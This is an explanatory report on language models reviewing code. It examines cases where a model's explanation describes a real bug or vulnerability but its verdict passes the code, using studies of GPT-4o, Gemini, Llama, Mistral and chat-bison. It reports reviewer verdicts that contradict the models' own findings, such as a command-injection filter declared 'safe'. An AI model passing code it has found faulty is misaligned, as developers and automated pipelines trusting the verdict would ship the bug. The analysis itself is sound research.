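# When a language model describes a bug and still declares the code correct

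## How a language model reviews code and how its verdict is checked

Code review is the examination of a program, or a proposed change to one, before other people depend on it. Programmers have traditionally reviewed each other's code, but many now give part of the job to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. These models process code much as they process prose. The model receives the code and a description of what it should do, then returns a verdict and an explanation. The verdict labels the code correct or faulty or, in a security review, safe or vulnerable. The explanation is the text the model gives to support the verdict.

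A language model reviewing code sometimes describes a real fault in its explanation but still passes the code in its verdict. This is called contradictory acceptance below. How much harm it does depends on which part of the review gets read, which depends on how the model writes the review and how other software uses it.

### Writing a review one token at a time

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software running the model then picks one token and appends it to the text. Later steps don't change earlier tokens.

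Let x be the prompt (the requirement plus the code), v the verdict and e the explanation. A model that writes its verdict first draws v from p(v | x) and then e from p(e | x, v). A model that writes its explanation first draws e from p(e | x) and then v from p(v | x, e). A verdict written first depends on the prompt but not on the text of the explanation, so the model may already have written "correct" when its explanation describes a bug. The verdict can still reflect a fault in the code, because the model processes all of the code before it writes its first token and may well detect the fault then.

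The prompt usually determines whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reasoning. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models with three prompts of increasing length. The longest tells the model that it is a senior software engineer, shows it a requirement and a Python function, and first asks whether the code satisfies the requirement, to be answered "only with YES or NO". The second and third steps ask for an explanation and repaired code, but only if the answer was NO, so this verdict-first prompt never asks a model to explain a YES. The middle prompt asks for a short explanation either way, also after the verdict. Jin and Chen also describe a common reasoning-first alternative, in which the model analyses the code step by step and then condenses its analysis into a yes or a no.

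Because a language model picks tokens by probability, the same prompt can produce different reviews on different runs. Researchers reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls how random the choice is, to zero. Jin and Chen warn that changes in the provider's servers can still cause slight variation.

### How a program extracts the verdict

The simplest method looks for "yes" or "no" in the answer, which works only if the program accounts for how the question was worded. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) check its own code with more than one prompt. One asked whether the code correctly implements the function, so "yes" meant the code passed. Another asserted that the code does not correctly implement the function and told the model to return "Yes" if this was true, so "yes" meant the code failed.

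ChatGPT did not always follow the second scheme. When it was shown a correct PHP function that adds up the cubes of the first few even numbers, it began its reply to the assertion with "No, the code does not implement" the function correctly. Under the instructions, "No" meant that the code was correct, but the sentence meant the opposite, so Yu and colleagues sensibly counted the reply as a finding of a bug. A program that kept only the first word would have recorded a pass, and the reply would have seemed to contradict itself even though its meaning was clear.

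Developers avoid much of this by asking for JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold, and that in strict mode the model's output will match it. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* shows how to use a schema when reviewing proposed code changes with Codex, the company's coding agent. In its version for the code-hosting service GitHub, the field overall_correctness may hold only "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", while overall_explanation may hold any nonempty text. Other fields hold a list of individual findings and a confidence score. A script then reads the fields by name and pastes the verdict, confidence score and explanation into a comment for the developers.

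Nothing in this arrangement checks whether the explanation agrees with the verdict. The schema requires the verdict to be one of two permitted strings and an explanation to be present, and a review whose explanation contradicts its verdict meets both requirements. A developer who reads the comment may still notice the contradiction.

Other pipelines remove that chance. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a program, and a pre-commit hook is a small script that runs just before the recording. *Codex CLI Automatic Code Review* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives a hook that instructs the model to exit with the number 1 if it finds any critical issue and with 0 otherwise. The script blocks the commit if the number is not zero. The text of the review has no influence on the outcome, because a branch in a program needs a value to test and a paragraph of English is awkward to test. Jin and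 Chen warn that a model's judgement may trigger or block later steps in this way. The same situation can arise without a commit. OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* describes a cycle in which Codex reviews a file, changes it, runs a validation and starts again if problems remain. If the review passes a faulty file, only the validation can still catch the fault.

The question of order also arises with JSON, though less visibly, because a model writes the fields one after another. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, quotes the company's documentation as saying that the output follows the order of keys in the schema. By that rule, the GitHub version of the review guide makes the model write its findings before its verdict. The version for GitLab, a rival hosting service, puts the verdict first and the findings last, so the model has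 to label the change before it has listed any problems. In both versions, the overall explanation follows the verdict.

Google's Gemini interface used to sort output fields alphabetically by default, according to documentation a developer quotes in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. In another forum thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer wanted the model to fill the "reasoning" field before "primary_categories" but found that it did the reverse. Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" moved it to the front, consistent with alphabetical sorting. Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that the interface now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

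Field order may matter less for newer "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they begin the answer. A post on a personal blog, *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, sets out this argument. It is plausible, since even a verdict in the first field would come after a good deal of text, though the pipeline may never store that text.

### How researchers know the right answer

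Checking a model's verdict requires knowing whether the code works, which is usually determined with unit tests. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Yu and colleagues counted generated code as incorrect if it failed any of its tests.

Most of the studies use a few public collections. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python problems written by crowdworkers, each with three tests and a reference solution. *QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues, 2017) contains 40 programs in Python and Java, each with a bug on a single line.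 The programs come from a contest in which programmers had one minute to find the fix.

Testing a reviewer requires both correct and buggy programs. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested models only on correct solutions, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, and the study could not measure how often models pass a bug. Their 2026 study therefore uses buggy/fixed pairs, which are two versions of one program, one with a known fault and one without. The model judges both against the same requirement. The buggy versions for HumanEval came from an existing set, and QuixBugs comes with both versions. For MBPP, the researchers joined fragments of buggy code to the rest of the correct solution. The pairs cover over 700 tasks and over 1,400 programs. A reviewer that always answers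 "yes" now gets exactly half of the programs right, and it can do better only if its answers depend on the few characters that differ. Each buggy program is also labeled with its kind of fault, such as a missing step or a wrong operator, so the researchers can check whether an explanation names the real bug.

Tests can prove a program wrong more easily than they can prove it right. In *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2021) examined 64 machine-made patches that passed the QuixBugs tests and discarded 33 as overfitting, meaning that they passed the tests without repairing the program. To catch such cases, Yu and colleagues also had three experienced developers read every repaired program. Reference solutions are imperfect checks too. Jin and Chen concede that a requirement in plain English may allow several behaviours,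 so a model that rejects the reference solution may have interpreted the requirement in a different but equally reasonable way. The collections are also public. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a catalogue of AI evaluations, lists this as a limitation of HumanEval, since its problems and tests may be in a model's training data.

Security has to be checked another way, because vulnerable code often passes all its tests. One of the programs in the study by Yu and colleagues takes a directory name from the user and lists the directory's contents. It works for any ordinary name but never checks the input, so an attacker can add a command and the machine will run it. Researchers often take their ground truth from security patches instead. When a real project repairs a vulnerability, they label the function before the patch vulnerable and the function after it safe. "Safe" here means only that this particular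 hole is closed, and the patched function may contain another that nobody has found. Yu and colleagues had no patches because ChatGPT had just written the code, so they scanned it with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known patterns of weakness, and the three developers checked the results by hand.

### Two errors with crossed names

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. In a false acceptance, the model judges buggy code correct, and the bug passes review. In a false rejection, it judges correct code faulty, and someone spends time looking for a bug that does not exist.

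Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and they do not agree on which is which. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, as if the reviewer were looking for good programs. Yu and colleagues treat buggy code as the positive class, as if it were looking for bugs. The terms change places:

| What happened | Name used here | Jin and Chen | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
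| Buggy code judged correct | false acceptance | false positive | false negative |
| Correct code judged faulty | false rejection | false negative | false positive |

This difference carries over to the summary statistics. In the study by Yu and colleagues, recall is the share of buggy programs that the model caught, so the false acceptance rate is one minus recall. Jin and Chen report the same rate as false positives.

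Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide a model's failure to catch bugs. When Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly about its own Python solutions to HumanEval, it was right about 122 of 164, an accuracy of 0.74. But 116 of those 122 were correct programs that it accepted. It caught only 6 of the 48 buggy programs and accepted the other 42.

### A worked example: the sum of squares

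One of those Python solutions makes a convenient specimen. The requirement is to take a list of numbers, round each one up to a whole number, square the results and add them. ChatGPT wrote, in effect:

```python
def sum_squares(lst):
    return sum([int(num) ** 2 for num in lst])
```

In Python, int() drops the fractional part of a number, so it turns 1.4 into 1 where the requirement calls for 2. For the list [1.4, 2], the function returns 1² + 2² = 5 instead of 2² + 2² = 8. A careless test can easily miss the bug because only positive numbers with a fractional part expose it. Whole numbers need no rounding, and dropping the fractional part of a negative number rounds it up, so −2.4 correctly becomes −2.

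When Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether this code was correct, it answered "No" and explained that the code rounds the numbers down although the task requires rounding up. The verdict is right and consistent with the explanation, which describes the real bug and is accurate for the inputs that matter.

A second review, made up for illustration and not produced by ChatGPT, could keep the explanation word for word but change the verdict to "correct". It would still contain everything a programmer needs to repair the function, and a person who read to the end would probably repair it. Both versions would be valid under the JSON schema from the OpenAI guide. A script that acts on the verdict alone would block the function in the first case and let it through in the second, and the function would go on returning 5.

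## What counts as describing a bug and then passing the code

The made-up review of sum_squares is easy to classify because the bug is known and the verdict plainly disagrees with the explanation. Real reviews are messier. To classify one, a reader has to compare the verdict with the explanation, which requires only the text of the review, and then compare the explanation with the code, which requires already knowing what is wrong with the code.

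A contradictory acceptance is a review whose verdict passes the code while its explanation describes the code as faulty. In a contradictory rejection, the verdict fails the code while the explanation describes it as correct. Both definitions depend only on the review's text, so either can apply whether or not the code works. A confirmed case is a contradictory acceptance in which the code is buggy, the explanation names that bug, and the verdict is "correct" or, in a security review, "safe". *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a paper on auditing models' security reviews, mentions a hazard of free-form reasoning in which a model may identify a vulnerability step by step and still conclude "Safe".

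Jin and Chen built a test that checks only whether a verdict contradicts its explanation. They gave GPT-4o, as judge model, each verdict with its explanation, told it not to assess the code, and had it label the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. GPT-4o also labeled each contradiction as either "YES_but_negative", which this report calls a contradictory acceptance, or "NO_but_positive", a contradictory rejection. Because GPT-4o ignored the code, a review that accepts a correct function but describes a nonexistent bug also counts as a contradiction.

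In a separate test, GPT-4o compared the explanations of buggy programs with the known type of bug and its symptoms. A case would be confirmed only if the same review received a "YES_but_negative" in one test and a match in the other. Jin and Chen report the two tests separately and give match rates only for buggy programs that the models rejected, so the number of confirmed cases cannot be determined from their figures.

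### What it takes to name the bug

In one of Jin and Chen's examples, whether the model named the bug depends on the standard for a match. A function that counts the digits of a number should loop until the number reaches 0, but the faulty version stops at 12. The reviewing model quoted the faulty condition, wrote that the loop should continue until the number became 0, and gave inputs on which the function fails. The test still recorded a mismatch on the type of bug, because the model described missing logic and the label was "value misuse". A better standard than matching categories is whether a programmer could repair the function from the explanation. A programmer could do so here, so it is reasonable to say that the model named the bug.

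*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of hardware designs, sets the standard differently. It sorts explanations into grounded (naming the real defect), spurious (asserting a defect that does not exist) and vague. Two judge models from different companies assign the labels after seeing the specification, the buggy and correct versions of the design, and the output of the failing simulation. A third model settles disagreements, and a person checks every explanation labelled spurious. The "vague" label is useful because a remark such as "edge cases may need attention" is true of almost any program and identifies no bug.

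Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, introduced SecLLMHolmes, an automated test built on 228 C and Python code samples. Each sample comes with an explanation, written by security experts, of why it is or is not vulnerable. GPT-4 classifies a model's response as yes, no or no answer, and summarises its reasons in at most 100 words. The program compares this summary with the experts' explanation by counting shared words, by measuring the similarity of numerical representations of the two texts, and by asking GPT-4 whether they agree. The reasoning counts as correct if at least two of these comparisons find a match.

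The researchers checked 50 summaries by hand and found that GPT-4 had judged 48 of them correctly. The other two comparisons are cruder measures of resemblance, but together they can outvote GPT-4. They could match "The filter stops command injection" with "the filter does not stop command injection" because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

### A grid for buggy code

A review of a buggy program gives a verdict, which is right or wrong, and an explanation, which may or may not describe the bug. The reviews in this table are made up, and all are of the faulty sum_squares function.

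| | Explanation names the rounding bug | Explanation does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: faulty | "Faulty. int() turns 1.4 into 1 instead of 2." The review is sound. | "Faulty. The function crashes on an empty list." The verdict is right but the reason is false, since the function returns 0. |
| Verdict: correct | "Correct. int() turns 1.4 into 1 instead of 2." This is a confirmed case. | "Correct. int() rounds every number up." This is an ordinary false acceptance, and the explanation supports it. |

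The review "Correct. The function crashes on an empty list" also belongs in the bottom right cell. It is a contradictory acceptance, but not a confirmed case, because the function does not crash on an empty list. Contradictory rejection is easiest to see with a repaired function that does round up. The review "Faulty. The function rounds each number up, squares it and adds the results, as required" describes that code accurately but gives the wrong verdict.

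Several studies of security review do not count the confirmed case separately. The chart of outcomes in *QuiLL* (2025) has segments for a correct prediction with a correct reason, a correct prediction with an incorrect reason, and an incorrect prediction with an incorrect reason, but none for an incorrect prediction with a correct reason. *DREA* (2026) grades explanations only where the model correctly flagged vulnerable code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) credits a model on vulnerable code only if both the prediction and the reasoning are right. This is a sensible guard against right verdicts with wrong reasons, but it gives a confirmed case the same score as a review that noticed nothing.

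Ullah and colleagues count wrong answers with correct reasoning, but this category is wider than the confirmed case. Half of their hand-written programs are patched versions, so the category would also include responses that accurately explain why patched code is safe and then call it vulnerable.

### A filter that stops only at the semicolon

Ullah and colleagues also print an example of the confirmed case. The code is meant to prevent command injection, an attack in which someone slips an extra command into text that a program passes to the operating system. The filter copies the user's text one character at a time and stops if it meets a semicolon, in effect like this:

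```c
char *new_cmd = malloc(strlen(cmd) + 1);
int i = 0;
while (i < strlen(cmd)) {
    if (cmd[i] == ';') break;
    new_cmd[i] = cmd[i];
    i++;
}
return new_cmd;
```

A semicolon separates commands in a Unix shell. If an attacker enters "ls; rm notes.txt", the filter keeps "ls" and drops the command to delete the file. But the filter lets through other ways to add a command. "ls && rm notes.txt" runs the second command if the first succeeds, a vertical bar feeds the output of one command into another, and a dollar sign can insert the result of a command.

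The reviewer was chat-bison, a chat model based on Google's PaLM 2. Its prompt gave it the role of a security expert, a definition of the vulnerability, a vulnerable example, the patch for that example and the reasoning behind the patch. In its analysis, the model wrote that the code checks for ";" but not for "|", "$" or "&&", so command injection was possible. Then, under the heading "Decision", it declared the code safe from command injection.

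This meets all three conditions. Ullah and colleagues wrote the code to be vulnerable, the model explains why it is vulnerable and even lists characters that get past the filter, and its verdict is "safe". The model gave that verdict after describing the vulnerability, so the error did not come from committing to a verdict too early.

The model may have named the wrong function in its analysis. It attributed the check to cmd_files, but the function that Ullah and colleagues print is called validate_cmd. The program is in their hardest group, whose programs have several functions, so cmd_files may be another function in it. Even if the name is wrong, the mistake matters little. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, the instructions for checking reported bugs are to correct a wrong line number and to reject a report only if the bug itself is wrong. The same rule suits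 a model's explanation of a bug.

### Faults that the reviewer sets aside

A review can mention a weakness and still be right to pass the code, as long as the weakness doesn't violate the stated requirement. Jin and Chen had models judge whether code met a requirement, and some of the false rejections came from complaints that had no basis in the requirement, such as slowness or untidy style.

The same reasoning can lead a model to accept a real bug. Suppose it reviews the faulty sum_squares and writes, "int() drops the fraction, but the list will contain only whole numbers, so the code is correct." The verdict is a false acceptance based on a misreading of the requirement, which asks for rounding. But the explanation is consistent with the verdict because it treats the behaviour as acceptable. A contradictory acceptance needs an explanation that presents the behaviour as a fault under the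 question asked.

The question put to the model may cover only one kind of vulnerability. Ullah and colleagues asked about one kind at a time, so a model that calls code "safe from command injection" and mentions a memory error has not contradicted itself. It would contradict itself if it mentioned the memory error and called the code "safe" without qualification.

Retractions need similar care. A model reasoning step by step may write that int() turns 1.4 into 1, then wrongly conclude that squaring removes the difference, and finish with "correct". The explanation as a whole supports that verdict, so this is an ordinary false acceptance, though the retracted description is a useful clue. If the model instead gives the verdict "faulty" first and then concludes in its explanation that the code is sound, the result is a contradictory rejection, because the model cannot go back and change the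 verdict.

The chat-bison example is slightly uncertain because Ullah and colleagues abridged the answer, with dots marking gaps before the analysis of the filter and inside the decision. A sentence in one of the gaps could have withdrawn the point about "|" and "&&". That is unlikely, since they present the answer as a mismatch between reasoning and decision, but only the full text would show for certain.

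A hedged statement, such as "this could fail if the list contains 1.4", can also describe a bug. Whether it does depends less on the word "could" than on the condition attached to it. The requirement allows 1.4 and the function definitely fails on it, so a verdict of "correct" contradicts the statement. "This could fail if the caller passes no list at all" describes a case the requirement does not cover, so the code can still pass.

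Security is a little different because a vulnerability is itself a possibility that an attacker can exploit. Chat-bison's phrase "a possibility of command injection" therefore fully describes the vulnerability. Jin and Chen suggest prompts that make the model separate possible risks from confirmed violations, and the *PROBE* instructions tell the checking model to put its uncertainty in a separate confidence field. Either approach would leave fewer hedges for someone else to interpret. Jin and Chen use the label "unclear" for explanations that are still too vague or mixed to classify.

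### Misread code, other bugs and wrong labels

An explanation can point to the right lines and still misunderstand them. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, asked models whether two programs for the same problem always give the same output. They had OpenAI's o4-mini judge 900 pairs three times each and kept the 81 that it got wrong at least twice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 9 of these. The researchers sorted the other 72 by hand:

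| Category | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge failure (17) | The model misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
| | It lacked mathematical or algorithmic knowledge | 5 |
| | It misunderstood what equivalence means | 1 |
| Reasoning failure (38) | It concluded too early from a surface resemblance | 11 |
| | It misread the behaviour that decides the question | 6 |
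| | It missed a detail of the implementation | 21 |
| Model was right (17) | It found an input on which the programs really differ | 4 |
| | The problem allows more than one valid output | 13 |

In one of the six cases of misread behaviour, both programs count pairs using pointers, variables that mark positions in the data. The pointers move left in one program and right in the other. The model correctly identified this movement as relevant, but treated the difference in direction as proof that the programs behave differently. According to Sun and colleagues, it had misinterpreted the rule for counting.

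An explanation like that identifies the right place in the code but not what happens there, so it does not name a bug. It also agrees with the model's verdict. The case's identifier begins with "FP", which would normally mean that the model had wrongly called the programs equivalent, and so had argued for one answer and given the other. But according to the description, the model concluded that the programs differ, so a mistake in the identifier is more likely.

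None of the categories covers a verdict that contradicts its own explanation. This is only weak evidence that such cases were rare among the 72, because the researchers were looking for the causes of errors and could have classified a contradiction under whatever reasoning error came with it. A second researcher checked the classification, but the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement.

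An explanation may also name a real bug that is different from the labelled one. The semicolon filter as printed has a second fault. It never writes the zero byte that must end text in C, so whatever reads the result may run on into leftover memory. A review that noted only this fault and then called the code "safe" without qualification would contradict itself about a real bug, yet a grader with only the label "command injection" would say that the explanation had missed the point. *DREA* counts a plausible vulnerability as wrong reasoning if it differs from the documented one. This rule keeps grading simple, but the full title of *PROBE* reports that coding agents find different bugs than maintainers fix, so the rule may exclude more than a few cases like this one. A fairer rule would count the review as a confirmed case once somebody has produced an input that triggers the other bug.

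Sometimes the label is wrong. Sun and colleagues treated two programs as equivalent if both passed all the tests for their problem, but in 17 of the 72 cases they judged that the model was right to disagree with the label. In four, it had found a real difference, such as a failure when two items collide in a hash table. In the other 13, the problem accepted several valid answers, so two accepted programs could print different ones. These 17 doubtful labels are 1.9% of the 900 pairs, and the true share could be higher because the researchers inspected only cases where the model disagreed with the label.

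A wrong label puts a review in the wrong cell of the grid. If a program labelled correct has a bug, a review that describes the bug and answers "correct" counts as a right verdict with a mistaken explanation, when it should count as a confirmed case.

### Unfaithful explanations and conflicting answers

A contradiction is visible in a single review, but an unfaithful explanation, one that does not reflect what actually produced the verdict, may leave no trace there. Ullah and colleagues renamed functions in 12 vulnerable programs to "non_vulnerable_func", which does not change how the code runs. When they asked CodeLlama-13B, a model from Meta, the plainest version of the question, 8 of the 12 answers went from right to wrong. The name evidently affected the verdict. If a model passes such a function and explains that its memory buffer is large enough, the explanation agrees with the verdict,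 and the reader never learns that the name had an influence.

Ullah and colleagues use "faithful reasoning" differently, to mean correct reasoning that accompanies a correct answer. In that sense, the chat-bison review is unfaithful simply because its reasoning and verdict do not match.

A model's answers to two separate questions can also conflict while each is consistent with itself. Ullah and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 a function that opens a file and reads from it without checking that the file opened. The model answered no when asked directly whether the code had this kind of flaw. When asked to work through the code in steps, as a security expert would, it found that the check was missing and reported the vulnerability. Neither answer is a contradictory acceptance, because the first passed the code without describing the bug and the second described the bug and reported it. Yu and colleagues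 asked ChatGPT about its own code in two ways, which can produce the same kind of conflict.

A model can give conflicting verdicts when asked the same question again. Sun and colleagues got inconsistent answers across three identical runs for 162 of their 900 pairs. Such conflicts show that a model's verdicts are unstable, whereas in the chat-bison review the model describes a fault and passes the code in the same answer. Even there, the text cannot show whether the analysis affected the decision. Testing this requires an experiment, such as editing the analysis and checking whether the verdict changes.

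## How often explanation and verdict disagree in code review

Chat-bison's review of the semicolon filter proves that a model can describe a bug and still pass the code, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Jin and Chen gave about 700 buggy/fixed pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, and counted the contradictions. For Gemini, Llama and Mistral, between 2% and 5% of all reviews passed the code while describing it as faulty. For GPT-4o the share was about 0.1%. Some of these reviews found fault with correct code, so the published figures are only an upper limit on how often a model describes a real bug and still passes the code.

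### Contradictions in five models

The counts come from the two prompts that ask for an explanation. The shorter prompt asks for a reason for either verdict, while the longer one asks for a reason and a repair only after a NO. Jin and Chen call a review "inconsistent" if GPT-4o labelled it contradictory or unclear.

Few of GPT-4o's own reviews were inconsistent, 24 with the shorter prompt and 39 with the longer one, compared with 185 and 128 of Gemini's. On MBPP, Claude's inconsistent reviews rose from 60 to 89 when the prompt also asked for a repair. On QuixBugs, which has only 80 programs counting both versions, Llama's rose from 4 to 16 and Mistral's from 2 to 18. Jin and Chen suggest that planning and justifying a repair gives a model more opportunities to be inconsistent, especially on a small collection. Gemini's results fit this explanation only on QuixBugs, where its count rose from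 0 to 8. On the two larger collections, Gemini was more consistent with the longer prompt.

Jin and Chen then split the contradictions by direction. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and 93% of those reviews rejected the code while describing it favourably. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, but 88% of those reviews passed the code while finding fault with it. The same was true of 73% of Llama's 98 contradictions and 72% of Mistral's 158. Jin and Chen describe Claude's contradictions as more balanced.

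Of GPT-4o's 63 inconsistent reviews, 61 were contradictions and 2 were too vague or mixed for the judge to classify. Of Gemini's 313, 147 were contradictions and 166, more than half, were too unclear to classify. Some of those 166 may also have passed a program while describing a real bug.

### From counts to rates

Calculating a rate requires the number of reviews behind each count, which can be worked out from the error rates. When asked only for a verdict, Llama rejected 398 of the correct MBPP programs (74.7%), which implies a total of 533. GPT-4o rejected 184 (35.9%), which implies 513. The percentages for Gemini, Claude and Mistral also fit a total of 533. Adding 164 pairs from HumanEval and 40 from QuixBugs gives 717 pairs for GPT-4o and 737 for each of the others. Each pair has two programs, and each program went through both prompts, so GPT-4o wrote 2,868 reviews and the others wrote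 2,948 each.

The rates below were calculated from Jin and Chen's percentages and do not appear in their paper. Rounding could change a count by about one. The last two columns use the number of times each model gave that verdict, which was also calculated from the error rates.

| Model | Contradictory acceptances (share of all reviews) | Contradictory rejections (share of all reviews) | Contradictory share of "correct" verdicts | Contradictory share of "faulty" verdicts |
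|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 (0.1%) | 57 (2.0%) | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 129 (4.4%) | 18 (0.6%) | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 (2.4%) | 26 (0.9%) | 33% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 114 (3.9%) | 44 (1.5%) | 15% | 2% |

For someone who relies on "correct" verdicts, the most important figure is the share of them that the explanation contradicts. Llama's explanations rarely contradicted its verdicts overall, but it accepted only about 215 programs in 2,948 reviews, and the explanation contradicted the verdict in a third of those acceptances.

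The tendency Jin and Chen report in GPT-4o, to reject code that its own explanation supports, mostly reflects how often it rejects code overall. It rejected about 88% of all the programs it reviewed, so if contradictions had fallen on its reviews at random, about 88% of them would have been rejections. The actual share was 93%, a difference of three or four reviews out of the 61 that contradicted themselves. GPT-4o's rejections contradicted themselves about as often as Mistral's did. GPT-4o stands out because its acceptances hardly ever did.

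Llama shows the reverse. It rejected about 93% of the programs, but nearly three quarters of its contradictions came from the 7% it accepted. Its tendency to reject code cannot explain this imbalance.

The shares of "correct" verdicts that contradict their explanations are uncertain because the longer prompt let a model answer YES without explaining, and an unexplained YES cannot be contradictory. If no model explained a YES under that prompt, all the contradictory acceptances came from the shorter one, where they would make up 22% of acceptances for Gemini, 23% for Mistral and 85% for Llama. The Llama figure is implausibly high, so Llama probably explained some of its acceptances under the longer prompt without being asked. If anything, the shares in the table are therefore too low, provided that GPT-4o labelled the reviews correctly.

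### How many of them name a real bug

Every confirmed case is also a false acceptance, so the number of false acceptances is a ceiling on the number of confirmed cases, and Jin and Chen's error rates are enough to calculate it. For Llama the sum looks like this:

| Collection | Buggy programs | Accepted, shorter prompt | Accepted, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.71%, or 11 | 6.10%, or 10 |
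| MBPP | 533 | 0.38%, or 2 | 1.88%, or 10 |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 5.00%, or 2 | 30.0%, or 12 |
| Total | 737 | 15 | 32 |

Llama accepted buggy code 47 times, but it accepted code about 72 times while describing a fault in it. At least 25 of those 72 acceptances must have been of correct programs, where the fault Llama described did not exist or did not violate the requirement.

The same sum gives 137 false acceptances for Gemini and 120 for Mistral. The QuixBugs counts slightly lower the maximum number of these that could be contradictory for both models. With the shorter prompt, Gemini accepted 9 buggy QuixBugs programs, but GPT-4o found no inconsistencies in any of Gemini's QuixBugs reviews, so none of those 9 can be a contradictory acceptance. Mistral accepted 16, but only 2 of its QuixBugs reviews were inconsistent, so at least 14 of the 16 cannot be contradictory acceptances.

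| Model | False acceptances | Ceiling on confirmed cases | Contradictory acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 137 | 128 | 129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 47 | 72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 120 | 106 | 114 |

Mistral must also have described faults in some correct programs, at least about 8. The ceiling is almost uninformative for Gemini, since it would allow nearly all of Gemini's contradictory acceptances to be confirmed cases. For that to be true, Gemini would have to have described a fault in almost every buggy program it accepted, which is unlikely. Claude's ceiling is 71 and GPT-4o's is about 4.

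The calculation assumes that Jin and Chen took the contradictions and the error rates from the same set of reviews, which seems to be the case. They sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by the complaint the model had made. The reconstructed rejections for all five models add up to 4,509, or exactly 4,190 without Mistral's 319 under the shorter prompt. Jin and Chen probably left that group out of the sorting, and an exact match would be unlikely if the reconstruction were wrong.

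The ceilings still depend on a single run. Jin and Chen report a second set of error rates for the longer prompt, as the baseline for an experiment on reducing false rejections. In that set, Llama's false acceptances are 23 rather than 32, which would lower its ceiling to 38 and strengthen the conclusion about imagined faults. Gemini's are about 80 rather than 57, which would raise its ceiling to around 150, too high to be a useful limit.

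The number of contradictory acceptances of buggy code could be zero for every model, because each accepted enough correct programs to account for all of its contradictory acceptances. If a model contradicts itself at the same rate when it accepts buggy programs as when it accepts correct ones, Gemini, Llama and Mistral would each have roughly 16 to 18 contradictory acceptances of buggy code, or about 1% of the 1,474 reviews each wrote of buggy programs. The true figure could be higher, because a buggy program contains a real bug to describe, or lower, because a confirmed case requires the explanation to name the actual bug and not some other fault.

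Suppose a model correctly accepts the repaired sum_squares but wrongly explains that the function crashes on an empty list. A developer who believed the explanation whenever it contradicted the verdict would block correct code in this case, and in at least 25 of the 72 cases where Llama accepted code while describing a bug in it.

Jin and Chen's classification of 4,190 complaints from reviews that rejected correct code shows how readily these models invent faults. Of these complaints, 48.2% were broad claims that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without an input that would show the failure. Another 14.1% added a requirement that was not in the task. In all of these reviews, the verdict also called the code faulty. When a model accepts correct code and then describes a bug in it, it may be inventing a fault in the same way.

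### How far to trust the judge model

All of these rates depend on GPT-4o's labels. Jin and Chen asked it for a confidence score and a short piece of evidence with each label so that people could audit the results, but they report no comparison with human labels. *Beyond True or False* reports one for its judge, GPT-5, which had the different task of matching explanations to documented vulnerabilities. Measured against labels that two annotators had agreed on, GPT-5 was wrong on 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches.

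Even a small error rate matters when contradictions are rare. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled 2% of all reviews as contradictory, that would account for about 59 of Llama's 98 contradictions.

Random labelling errors by GPT-4o could account for most of the contradictory rejections, but probably not for the contradictory acceptances. Llama gave about 2,730 "faulty" verdicts, and GPT-4o labelled only 26 of them contradictory. Even if all 26 labels were mistakes, the error rate would be about 1%. At that rate, GPT-4o would have wrongly labelled about two of Llama's 215 acceptances contradictory, but it labelled 72 that way.

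A systematic labeling error could have inflated the figures for contradictory acceptance. According to the instructions, "YES_but_negative" means that the explanation argues that the code is incorrect or fails the requirement. Jin and Chen, however, describe Gemini in their results as answering YES while "highlighting potential defects", which is a much lower bar. For example, a remark that correct code would be slow on a very long list highlights a potential defect without contradicting a YES. If GPT-4o counted such remarks, the figures are too high, and no comparable mistake would inflate the contradictory rejections by as much. Reading 50 of Gemini's 129 cases by hand would probably show whether this happened.

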